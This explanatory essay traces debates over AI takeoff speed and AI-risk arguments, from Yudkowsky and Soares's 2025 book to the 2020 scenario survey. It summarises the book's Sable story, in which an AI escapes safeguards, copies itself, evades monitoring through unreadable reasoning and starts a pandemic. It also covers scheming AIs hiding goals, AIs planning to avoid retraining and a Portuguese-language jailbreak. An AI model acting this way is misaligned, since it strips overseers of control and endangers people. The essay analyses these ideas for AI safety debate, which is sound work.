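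After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which had published the widely read fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, moved his forecast for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's colleague Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that followed. Mowshowitz puts the probability of such an AI in 2027 a little below 50%, and warns that some people have begun to treat a possibility as the expected case.

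The record of earlier forecasts gives some support to the revisions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results and found that forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had underestimated AI most. AI experts had also predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had predicted only slightly faster progress. This comparison is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but it covers a short period, mostly concerns what models can do, and provides little evidence about the moment when they start to improve themselves without help.

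Christiano's own forecast has changed more than most. In about 2023 he thought the 2030s the most likely decade for AI that transforms the world. In November 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. In a lecture that month, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil, one of the more sceptical participants, gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Even Erdil's estimate is high enough that the premise can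 hardly be called refuted.

### Almost nothing in the output figures

Christiano defines a slow takeoff in terms of economic output, on which AI has so far had little effect. Furman used a Federal Reserve forecasting model to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised American output by about 0.3%. The extra spending came to 1.3% of output, but companies imported about three-quarters of what they bought. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings his estimate to about 0.6%. He left out productivity because the signs of improvement are "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found small effects on productivity, and thought the recent improvement probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026.

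Christiano's definition is based on world output, so the imports count. But the extra American spending, including imports, totals well under 1% of world output, and a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year.

If the forecasts for 2027 are right, there may not be time for a slow takeoff by this definition. To complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028, the world economy would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 if it grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026. A slow takeoff is still possible after a burst of progress in AI if factories, laws and customers delay the first one-year doubling until the 2030s. In a comment from about 2023, Christiano wrote that takeoff would very likely be slow if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world. For comparison, Furman's figures imply that the entire American economy produces about $34 trillion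 a year.

Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that there would be no economic warning has therefore held up better so far than Christiano's picture of AI disrupting everything first. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would also expect weak output. They accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change. The growth rate in 2026 could be the same whether AI is about to overturn the economy or will take decades to be absorbed into it.

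## The 2025 restatement by Yudkowsky and Soares

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of foom, used to argue from a fast takeoff, so the book raises the question of whether he now argues without one, and whether he had already done so before.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) sets out the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without knowing what behaviour the numbers encode, so AIs are "grown, not crafted". Training a system to succeed also makes it act as if it wanted to succeed. It may end up wanting something other than what its makers rewarded, just as people crave ice cream even though natural selection favoured survival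 and reproduction. A system cleverer than all of humanity would have little use for people and would win any conflict with them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds such a system with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and they want a treaty to stop the research.

In three chapters, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable. It gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only later.

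### What Collier charged and what she withdrew

Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention how fast AI improves in any step of the book's argument. Clara Collier thinks this is an omission. In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, she calls fast takeoff a "key plank" of the earlier story and complains that they give it two sentences in the introduction and don't defend it. She argues that the book still needs it, because they say people will fail for lack of a second chance: "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She thinks this assumes that superintelligence will be too different from existing AI for anyone to learn about one by studying the other, whereas people can practise if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has already spent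 years there.

Collier reports that Yudkowsky disagreed after an earlier version of her review, saying he did not believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. She doesn't give his reasons, so the fullest defence of his view comes from Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute.

Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), accepts that the institute had talked about a rapid intelligence explosion since its early days, and that Yudkowsky still considers one at least somewhat likely. But he denies that the case for danger depends on one. He argues that four of its claims hold at any takeoff speed: superintelligence is possible, present methods produce alien minds, training an AI to be nice does not work, and nearly any AI will want power. He says only the claim about a single chance might seem to need a fast takeoff. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made Sable unable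 to improve itself much until people had lost control, to show that the argument works without an explosion.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares also make a concession about locality, which had mattered more than speed in 2008. They write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for a day when they could win. In their online supplement, they call it a hard question whether one AI will dominate. Harms believes that Yudkowsky's default guess is still a single winner, but the book's argument for the danger does not depend on that guess.

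In the version of the review that Harms read, Clara Collier called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". In a reply to his post, she agreed that this was not accurate. She said her drafts had tried to distinguish between foom, intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, and that she had then chosen the most extreme wording. The review now refers to fast takeoff instead. She still maintained that the book requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it.

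She also explained that she was not predicting a safe outcome, and that she would have agreed with a book that said superintelligence carried an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She objected that Yudkowsky and Soares claim to show that nothing anyone plans to do can work. Harms conceded that the book contains no argument that makes death certain, and said he would be somewhat skeptical of a reader who came away from it with Yudkowsky's level of confidence.

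### Whether the Sable story contains a jump

Collier's evidence for a discontinuity comes mostly from one night in the story. Galvanic, the company that made Sable, lets it think for sixteen hours, and in the book's words, "a new sort of mind begins to think". Sable realizes that it can change its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to acquire new skills, and works out how to escape. Its thoughts drift into something like a new language, which Galvanic's monitoring tools cannot interpret.

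A commenter who defended the book thought this was less abrupt than it sounds. Sable's abilities come from three engineering advances, which the commenter compared with the changes between recent generations of OpenAI's models. Engineers had also built Sable to reason in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words, and Collier admitted that she should have been more specific about this. In the book, AIs had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and a first successful plan has to come at some point, however gradual the progress.

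A second commenter thought Collier's point still held after the correction, because Sable's new way of thinking makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring at the same moment. But this commenter also thought the monitoring could fail without any gain in capability. For example, a humourless overseer might understand an earnest model, then stop understanding it once the model learned sarcasm.

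The book gives a real example of this. In late 2022 companies trained their models, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024 users could still get around the training by asking for forbidden content in Portuguese. The models did not need to become smarter for the safeguard to fail, which supports Harms's argument. But users found the weakness while it was fairly harmless and companies could work on it, so the example also illustrates Collier's view that gradual progress gives people practice.

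The story's assumptions about the rest of the world fit a slow takeoff less well. Kraus points out that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, no government has meaningful rules for AI, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He thought these assumptions were already unrealistic in 2025, and even less plausible in a future with AIs as capable as Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares removed the intelligence explosion from the takeover but kept the barely prepared world, the part of the fast-takeoff picture that Christiano had attacked in 2018.

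### Two meanings of "one try"

The claim that people get only one try can mean just that a failure with the first AI able to take over is permanent. It can also mean that this AI will be so unlike the last one people can safely study that nothing they learned will apply to it. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a post that collects critics of the book, quotes Christiano complaining that Yudkowsky "often equivocates" between the two. Christiano agrees that people must succeed on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same post, found that defenders of the book kept switching between saying that something is true and that it would be true even if AI improved gradually.

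Harms mostly defends the claim about permanence. He imagines an asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. People already have spacecraft and know a great deal about flying them, but they could not try again after a failure, which would be global, lethal and irreversible. He thinks present safety work is relevant to superintelligence but insufficient. The analogy does not depend on any jump in ability, but it does not settle whether the attempt will fail, because an engineer with enough relevant practice can succeed the first time.

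Matthew Barnett, who had catalogued the definitions of takeoff in 2020, rejected even the milder claim. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, he compared AI to genetically engineered people who become slightly healthier and smarter with each improvement in the technology. They would gradually fill the best jobs and own more of the world's wealth, and nobody could identify the moment when "the superhuman" arrived. If AIs come to run the world gradually like this, no single release has to be perfect, and developers can correct each one after seeing it fail.

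One reply was that the book means the first AI that would cause people to lose control of the world if they failed to align it, whatever that AI is called. Someone who rejects the conclusion must then argue either that people will always be able to contain a failure, as Barnett seems to believe, or that by the time they cannot, they will be good enough at alignment to succeed on the first try.

Another commenter answered that the point of no return may come long before any AI seizes power. The commenter thought that little of the stock market's value had depended on AI five years earlier. By 2025, people in the same discussion were arguing against a ban because it would likely cause a crash. On this view, competition carries everyone past the last chance to stop without warning. That would be a permanent failure without a critical try, which is much closer to Christiano's 2019 argument than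 to anything in the Sable story. So at least one person defended the book's conclusion with slow-takeoff reasons.

### Where a gap could come from

Collier's objection is strongest against the claim that earlier lessons will not carry over. Kraus likewise finds no clear reason in the book for a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. He guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and people. The online supplement says that an AI people can test without dying "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier techniques to expecting a spacecraft tested only on Earth to survive near Mars.

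However, a regime can change without a jump in ability. One reader of *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* suggested that AIs may scheme for several generations while developers believe their training works. The first version that could take over might be only slightly more capable than the one before, but it would be the first with anything to gain by acting. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn with gradual growth in capability, and it gives Yudkowsky and Soares a discontinuity that does not depend on foom. But it requires AIs to have goals that they hide well every time. The post's author replied that a chain of such assumptions supports near-certainty only if each is well over 90% likely. Five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have about a 59% chance of all being true.

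### How much practice would help

If an AI with hidden goals never makes a mistake, observers learn nothing about its intentions from gradual progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a training method produces such AIs, called schemers. If schemers always pass, twenty generations of clean tests leave the chance at 50%. If each generation of schemers has an independent 10% chance of being caught, all twenty pass only about 12% of the time, and a clean record lowers the chance that the method produces schemers to about 11%. The value of practicing on weak systems therefore depends on how often they make revealing mistakes. These mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since each generation is trained similarly, so the true benefit would probably be smaller.

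Detecting that an AI is scheming also does not fix the AI. In the book, a company with better monitoring might notice Sable's new way of thinking and stop, but then another company with fewer precautions would go ahead. Harms adds that developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs and have not changed course.

The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic quoted in the post, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period, when AIs go from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. In that period, people could have each generation of AIs help align the next.

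Splitting one leap into smaller steps reduces the danger only if people learn from each step or if the AIs that turned out well can protect them from a later one that did not. If ten successive generations each have a 5% chance of failing fatally, people survive all ten about 60% of the time, which is no better than one leap with a 40% chance of failure. If they learn enough along the way to reduce each chance to 1%, they survive about 90% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can count on either the learning or the protection. They argue that any AI able to solve alignment by itself would be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls the second claim rather bold, and thinks it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to offer useful ideas and safe enough not to kill anyone.

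Not all of the book's defenders thought that a gradual approach must fail. The book compares alignment with three kinds of engineering in which mistakes are unforgiving: space probes, which nobody can repair after launch; nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than people react; and computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for every flaw. One commenter thought that gradual work would probably succeed if people took all three comparisons seriously. The commenter's main complaint was that people use gradualism as a reason not to take them seriously, which is a fault people could correct.

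Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Someone who gives gradual progress even a 20% chance can reach that figure only by believing that catastrophe is at least 97.5% likely in the gradual case, since 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 97.5% = 99.5%. So Yudkowsky must either be almost sure of a jump or think gradual progress is almost as deadly. His answer to Collier suggests the latter, and the book does not justify that view. A single irreversible test is a good reason for alarm, but near-certainty also requires showing that people will learn very little from practice. Shlegeris reached a similar verdict in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He would happily recommend the book to a lay reader, but its thesis did not persuade him because it leaves out counterarguments he considers crucial.

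### How the book compares with his earlier texts

Some of the 2025 argument is old. The supplement's "different regime" is Yudkowsky's 2008 objection to testing in plainer words.

Yudkowsky's account of how an AI gets the wrong goals has changed less than Collier suggests. She writes that in 2006 he expected people to build AIs by hand, and feared that their values would shift suddenly as they improved themselves. She says he now assumes that AIs are "grown" and reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. Harms remembers the argument differently, and Yudkowsky's 2006 message to Hibbard, about a machine that learns the wrong goal from examples, supports Harms. In a 2025 conversation that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky again described an AI whose goals are roughly right in training but far from what its makers hoped for outside it. One message does not settle what he argued elsewhere, but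 he had given this reason before neural networks succeeded.

It is harder to believe that takeoff speed never mattered to Yudkowsky. In 2013 he wrote the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which his institute also included in his volume with Hanson. According to the outline in *New report*, his announcement of the paper, arguments for a fast intelligence explosion make up the bulk of it. MacAskill recalls that Yudkowsky entertained takeoffs lasting "days or seconds" in it. He could have defended a fast explosion at length without needing it for every conclusion, but five years after Hanson had challenged him on it, he was still putting much of his effort into defending it.

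In 2008 Yudkowsky had relaxed his assumptions separately, granting Hanson a slower takeoff in one exchange and a shared one in another. The book relaxes more of them at once. It doesn't require the AI to improve itself much, and it allows that there may be thousands like it. But the danger still arrives quickly, since Sable, as Collier describes the plot, carries out its plan within months. The book therefore shows that Yudkowsky can make his case without foom, but not that he has described a slow takeoff.

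He also became more pessimistic about the case without a jump, which his 2008 chapter had treated as the easier one. In April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he wrote that survival was "unattainable". He still thinks an explosion fairly likely, and his conclusion has grown stronger, so he doesn't seem to be defending a conclusion whose premise had failed. But his argument has also changed. At some point he came to think that the slower case was nearly hopeless, for reasons that are not in the 2008 texts.

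The book is limited evidence of Yudkowsky's own views, because he wrote it with Soares and a short popular book leaves out much of what its authors believe. It is weaker evidence about anyone else. Collier thinks that most people in AI safety probably entered the field because of Yudkowsky in one way or another. Many of them may have read the version with foom, so his saying in 2025 that the argument does not need foom does not show what persuaded them. Even Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote that one of the most useful things he got from the book was seeing that the argument did not depend on foom.

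## What participants say, and what a change of reasons proves

Old texts record what people argued but seldom what persuaded them, so we have to rely on what the participants say about themselves and each other. They discussed this most directly in January 2019, in the comments on Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. Ngo had just been to a conference on beneficial AI, where he was struck by the variety of people's reasons for caring about safety. He had previously thought the different arguments were parts of one idea. Now he counted at least six, and thought a person could believe any of them without believing the others. Yudkowsky and Bostrom's explosion argument was first on his list, and the argument from competition was third. Others concerned misuse, the difficulty of giving an AI any chosen goal, and whether any human would be safe with absolute power.

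Several arguments for a conclusion normally make it more likely. Ngo was uneasy about relying on many arguments, because weak ones are easy to make up and a single strong one is worth more than many of them. But he also gave a reassuring comparison, which he credited to Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, people could have feared their deliberate use, an accidental detonation, a much larger chain reaction than expected, or political instability. Members of an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have disagreed about their reasons as much as AI safety researchers do, and they would still have been right to worry. The comparison works well for people who hold different reasons at the same time, but less well for someone who loses one reason and then finds another.

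### Two versions of a sentence

Ngo softened his warning about motivated cognition soon after publishing it. He had originally written about "your" conclusions and "your" reasons, wording that survives because Wei Dai quoted it in a reply. Dai, whom Bostrom had thanked in his 2004 essay on human evolution, thought this was unfair to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who had been involved from the early days. Dai said that many of the supposedly new arguments had appeared early, but that people later didn't write them up as clearly or emphasize them as much.

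Dai gave three examples. In proposing "coherent extrapolated volition", a plan for an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that human values are themselves unsafe. Yudkowsky had earlier described a "SysOp", an AI that in effect replaces the laws of physics with rules that leave fewer openings for harm. The third example was the early interest in a singleton, a single power at the top of the world. Dai said this interest came partly from expecting a local intelligence explosion and partly from a fear, which Dai shared, that competition among many powers might lead to unavoidably bad outcomes.

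Ngo apologized, said he had meant to assess the field as a whole, and offered to rewrite the sentence. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on the afternoon of 23 January, and within three hours a reader, David Moss, had quoted the new wording. It refers to "the conclusions of a field" and the reasons people give for them, and calls the growing number of arguments only "(weak) evidence" against their quality. The version on Ngo's own blog is the same, so anyone who quotes the sentence today is quoting a milder claim than the one Dai answered. The new claim is also about a field, which can change its reasons simply because different people join it, whereas motivated cognition happens in a person's mind.

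Bostrom's 2004 essay supports what Dai remembered. In it, Bostrom proposed a singleton as a way to control competition, and he wrote it long before anyone accused him of changing his reasons. Dai's two examples from Yudkowsky are less helpful because both are plans for what a dominant AI should do. They show that Yudkowsky worried about flawed human values, but not that he would have feared a world without a dominant AI. A comment on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* adds a better example, the early concern about whether a self-modifying AI would keep its values and could trust its later versions. As the commenter said, this concern has nothing to do with sudden growth.

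### Four shifts and three explanations

Ngo then told Dai how he thought the field had changed over the previous decade, adding that he was a newcomer and might be wrong. Only one of the four shifts he described is mainly about takeoff.

| What Ngo thought had changed | Connection with takeoff |
|---|---|
| More concern about getting an AI to adopt any intended goal, and about goals that arise by accident in training | None |
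| Less focus on recursive self-improvement and more on larger amounts of hardware, with more researchers expecting a slow takeoff | Direct |
| Aligning "prosaic" AI, built with known methods, seems more important and more feasible | Indirect |
| Critics have attacked the argument that a rational AI must pursue long-term goals insatiably | None |

Ngo offered three explanations for the shifts, which could all be partly true. New people might have joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. Or only the emphasis might have changed, because readers had misunderstood the original proponents or the proponents had stressed some of their beliefs too much. He said he would be surprised if any one of these explained most of the shifts.

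The arrival of new people fits the turnover account, and a change of emphasis fits the continuity account. The replacement account requires people to have stopped expecting a fast takeoff, kept their conclusion about AI risk, and looked for another argument to support it. Someone who stops expecting a fast takeoff and becomes less worried has changed their mind in the ordinary way, which is not enough for replacement.

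Dai agreed that the shifts were real and not entirely a matter of emphasis. Another participant thought they were mostly a matter of emphasis, and explained why people had stopped talking about self-improvement. If an AI needs five hundred separate abilities to take over the world, it is hard to imagine people building them all, so they assume the AI builds most of them itself. Successes in narrow areas of AI had made it seem that five abilities might be enough, and people could build that many. On this explanation, self-improvement was a route to dangerous AI, and people stopped discussing it when they saw a shorter one.

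Moss raised a different objection to the charge. He agreed that it would be worrying if people believed something for one reason, found that reason weak and switched to another. But he thought Ngo's list might equally describe a conclusion that several arguments had supported all along, or people who had moved to a closely related argument as they came to understand the problem. Ngo accepted that the pattern was not too concerning, which was why he called the evidence weak. He added that newer researchers seemed to consider an intelligence explosion less likely, though it was key to the original argument.

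Another reader suggested that a good outcome might require several things to go right, and that people worry about whichever seems hardest to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four such conditions, each with an independent 80% chance of being met. The chance that at least one fails is about 59%. If somebody then shows that one of the four was never a problem, the chance of failure is still about 49%. Someone could therefore lose their favourite argument, start citing another and remain nearly as worried without any motivated reasoning. But this explanation works only if they already believed in the other conditions when the first argument was refuted.

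### What Yudkowsky remembers

Yudkowsky has described his own change of emphasis more than once. In a 2017 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he said he had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for an AI that starts to improve itself, but now preferred to talk about "capability gain", meaning how much more powerful a system becomes with more resources and further optimization. He saw self-improvement as only one of the things that mattered, and mentioned the rapid progress of Go programs that did not improve themselves in this way. He said this before Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds*.

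In a 2021 written conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how much Christiano's arguments had changed his mind. Yudkowsky did not remember them changing it at all, but said he had "shifted a lot" because of AlphaZero (DeepMind's program for several board games) and the success of deep learning. He thought his mistake in 2008 had been to focus on the most interesting way AI could advance and on his strongest reply to Hanson. He had missed a duller way Hanson could be wrong, which was that people could make progress by applying enormous amounts of hardware to a problem. He blamed himself for letting an audience that took Hanson's objections very seriously influence what he thought about.

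Yudkowsky maintained that his arguments about self-improvement were correct, but were about something that had not happened yet because something else happened first. Ngo answered that such an argument also rests on the assumption that nothing else will make it irrelevant, and is wrong if that assumption fails. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had learned to state such assumptions explicitly. Ngo also argued that if people in 2008 had known that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have been less confident that self-improvement was the key to the danger. That seems right, and the same caution applies to any particular forecast of how AI will develop, including Christiano's.

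Yudkowsky also thought Ngo was wrong to take self-improvement for the central idea of the old debate. He said he had to spend a lot of time arguing about it because it was "the point where the other person got stuck". He had always meant it to explain how an AI could go far beyond people once it was capable enough, not how it would reach the human level. He also still believed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would foom if people lost control of it.

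The texts of 2008 support part of this. Yudkowsky did tell Hanson that people might spend years bringing an AI to a critical point, and Hanson did refuse to accept what Yudkowsky said would follow. But Hanson's resistance can't explain why the institute's 2010 paper, written for a wider audience, described the catastrophe the institute wanted to prevent as the result of an intelligence explosion. Since Yudkowsky says he kept his original belief, his recollection is closer to the continuity account than to replacement. It also describes a real change in what he emphasized, caused by events and not by Christiano.

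Readers of the same books disagree about what the older argument was. In a LessWrong exchange, one reader had understood Bostrom and Yudkowsky to expect that a team would find the last piece of some deep mathematics, complete its AI and soon take over. Another, who had read *Superintelligence* when it came out, had always thought this was only an example of how fast things could go. This reader remembered Bostrom and Yudkowsky thinking it more likely that a project with an ordinary lead would get through a quick takeoff first. The first reader then went back to Bostrom's chapters and found them frustratingly noncommittal. If these two readers had later moved to Christiano's view, they would have given up different arguments.

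### What others remember

Observers' reports are harder to check. William MacAskill said in a podcast interview that the newer arguments shared little with the older ones except their conclusion. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as admitting that he had no idea how many people held each argument, though he was certain that "many of the most prominent people are no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". Sammy Martin, who wrote the post, replied by citing Christiano's statement that safety researchers roughly agree that progress will have exploded by the time AI reaches the human level, and disagree about what happens before then. This is good evidence that many of them never stopped expecting an explosion. It does not fully answer MacAskill, because an explosion that comes after people have lost control is no longer the reason they lose it.

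In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson reported that some people worried less about foom but had new worries "just as serious". This is the closest thing to direct testimony for replacement. If his report is accurate, these people had lost confidence in the old reason but still thought the risk was as serious. He also wrote that far more people had become concerned about AI since 2008, that many of them concentrated on scenarios like Yudkowsky's, and that almost none were interested in his critique. So the people he describes had probably heard the fast-takeoff argument first, but he did not think his own objections had changed their minds.

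Hanson names nobody in that passage and gives no number, and he was about to argue against the new worries. He does not mention people who had stopped worrying altogether, so we cannot tell whether those who found new worries were typical. He thought his acquaintances' case for acting immediately had become weaker, and he doubted that the new worries could justify the same effort. He wrote that someone in the year 1000 who worried about cars, television or nuclear weapons would have been far too early.

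A defender of the older scenario, writing on LessWrong, had another explanation for why people moved towards the slower failure in the first part of *What failure looks like*. This writer suspected some optimism bias, but mostly thought Christiano had won by default, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had stopped arguing for their scenarios while he was publishing detailed posts about his. The writer had considered a point-by-point reply to Christiano's essay on takeoff, never finished one, and felt partly to blame. If this is right, people adopted the slow-takeoff case because it was the one being actively argued for, not because the fast-takeoff argument had been refuted. But this is a guess about other people's motives by someone who thought they were mistaken.

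All these people were also recalling opinions from years earlier, and people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. This should make us suspicious of anyone who says they believed something all along, and a dated text is the best way to check. It is harder to check whether a particular argument *persuaded* someone, because even an honest person may not know which of several arguments changed their mind.

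### The survey of 2020

With a survey, we don't have to rely on whoever happens to comment. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely. Some worked at organizations such as Yudkowsky's institute and AI Impacts, and others worked independently. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports the results from the 75 who replied, or 56%.

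The questions assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and asked how it had happened. In a later summary of the results, war and misuse, which don't involve an AI takeover, received 26% of the probability, and "other" scenarios received 25%. The remaining 49% went to three AI takeover scenarios, one from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and two from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. At least a few of the "other" answers were variations on these three. By 2020, researchers had no single agreed picture of the catastrophe.

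The shares are conditional on a catastrophe, so they don't measure how likely the researchers thought one was. Two people who put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 1% and 90% could have given identical answers. In the discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of its authors warned that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive and that people should treat the results only as "signposts". The author also confirmed that one question had combined the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little, and agreed that the instructions should have made this clear.

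The low response rate also makes the result less certain. Suppose that 25 of the 75 respondents had considered some slow scenario the most likely. Depending on what the other 60 people believed, the share among all 135 could be from 19% to 63%. The true figure would probably be far from both extremes, but researchers who like discussing scenarios may well have been more likely to respond.

Even a perfect survey in 2020 could not show whether anyone had changed their mind. Those 25 researchers could have given the same answers if they had all joined the field after 2016 and never expected foom, which would support turnover, or if they had all defended foom in 2010, which would support replacement. Telling the two apart would have required asking the same people in, say, 2012 and 2020, and following those who left the field in between.

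### The people who left

Leavers matter because of an effect that the economist Philip Trammell described in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. People who hear an unusual claim examine a few of the arguments for it, and those who find them unconvincing lose interest. Eventually most people who know the arguments well believe the claim, and they may conclude that anyone who disagrees has not engaged with the arguments. This can happen even if the claim is false. One reader doubted that the effect would last, because people who stay long enough also hear the weak arguments and the replies, which should make them less confident.

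A similar effect can make a field appear to have replaced its reasons. Suppose that a hundred people start working on AI safety because they expect a fast takeoff, and that sixty of them later stop expecting one. Forty-five of the sixty lose interest and leave. The other fifteen stay because they find the argument from competition convincing, and their reasoning may be sound. All fifty-five people still in the field are worried, and more than a quarter of them have changed their reasons. An observer would see the same conclusion supported by different arguments, even though three-quarters of those who gave up the premise also gave up the conclusion.

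A LessWrong user shared Trammell's argument about five years after *Superintelligence* came out. In the discussion, Matthew Barnett said he had engaged with the arguments for AI risk and still doubted the main ones. He thought researchers had become more optimistic as more of them accepted continuous takeoff, and that there had been "a shift in arguments". A reader called ofer asked which core argument of Bostrom's book researchers no longer accepted. Barnett answered that many he had spoken to were suspicious of the idea that one project would leap ahead of the rest of the world. He asked why anyone would need new arguments if the old ones were sound.

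Daniel Filan, another reader, thought that different people were now writing and that few had changed their minds. Barnett replied that this was still evidence against the old arguments, because the new people would have used them if they had been convincing. This seems too strong, since researchers rarely publish an argument that someone else has already made well. ofer also pointed out that writing about a problem Bostrom left out does not show that Bostrom was wrong. Researchers' choice of topic also depends on where they can make progress. Barnett distinguished between accepting a problem in theory and thinking that work on it would be productive, and another participant suggested that new research organizations wanted problems on which they could report tangible results.

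Barnett's distinction between refining an argument and shifting it is more useful. He counted the worry about goals that arise by accident in training as a refinement, because it divides the old problem of giving an AI the right goal into two parts. He did not think a gradual loss of human influence refined anything in Bostrom's book. When ofer objected that Bostrom's chapters on goals do not depend on a single winner, Barnett said the single winner was why people had to solve everything in advance. Bostrom had compared humanity to children playing with a bomb and to sparrows who want to raise an owl. Barnett suggested that in a gradual version, the children would get increasingly powerful firecrackers, and the sparrows would train a population of small owls before getting a big one.

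By the end of the discussion, Barnett regretted having called himself an optimist. He doubted the traditional sources of AI risk, but expected that future civilization would by default have values quite different from his own, mostly because of general drift and competitive incentives. He did not seem to be trying to rescue Bostrom's conclusion. He had rejected one argument for a bad future while believing another, and people who were more worried about AI could have done the same.

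### How much confidence a shift should cost

Ngo and Dai also disagreed about how much the shifts should matter. Ngo thought that new people with new reasons, or old proponents who had changed their minds, were weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai answered that even an important field would have some of both, so the shifts counted as evidence only if there were *more* of them than one would expect in such a field. Ngo replied that the expected amount "is not a special point". He had found more shifts than he had expected, which had lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

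Probability theory can settle most of this. A shift lowers confidence in a concern if the shift was more likely to happen with an unsound concern than with a sound one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shift like this one has probability 0.6 when the concern is sound and 0.8 when it is not. For someone who starts at 50%, confidence becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.3 / 0.7,

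or about 43%. Someone who starts at 90% ends at about 87%. In this example the shift is what one should expect of a sound field, since it happens more often than not, but it is still evidence against the field. So Dai's condition was not quite right, because it left out what one should expect of an unsound field.

There can nevertheless be an amount of change that makes no difference, as this invented example shows:

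| Amount of change | Probability if the concern is sound | Probability if it is unsound | Confidence afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Some | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| A lot | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |

Someone who finds some change in a field's reasons should stay at 50%, and someone who finds little should become more confident. Ngo had believed there was little change and then discovered more, so he was right to lower his confidence. Dai eventually accepted this, having first taken Ngo to mean that anyone who finds any change should trust the field less.

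It is hard to estimate the two probabilities, or even to tell which is larger. Researchers in a sound field learn from new evidence, so they should revise their arguments fairly often, while those in a dogmatic field might repeat the same argument for fifty years. If researchers changed their reasons because neural networks succeeded, the two probabilities should be nearly equal, since that success was almost as likely whether or not AI is dangerous. The shift looks much worse if they changed their reasons just after somebody refuted the old one, and stayed exactly as confident.

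It would also be a mistake to treat Ngo's four shifts as independent, because the success of neural networks probably contributed to at least three of them. It made people think about larger amounts of hardware, known methods, and the goals that training produces. Four independent shifts with the probabilities in the first example would reduce confidence from 50% to about 24%, but shifts with a common cause should reduce it less, because they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

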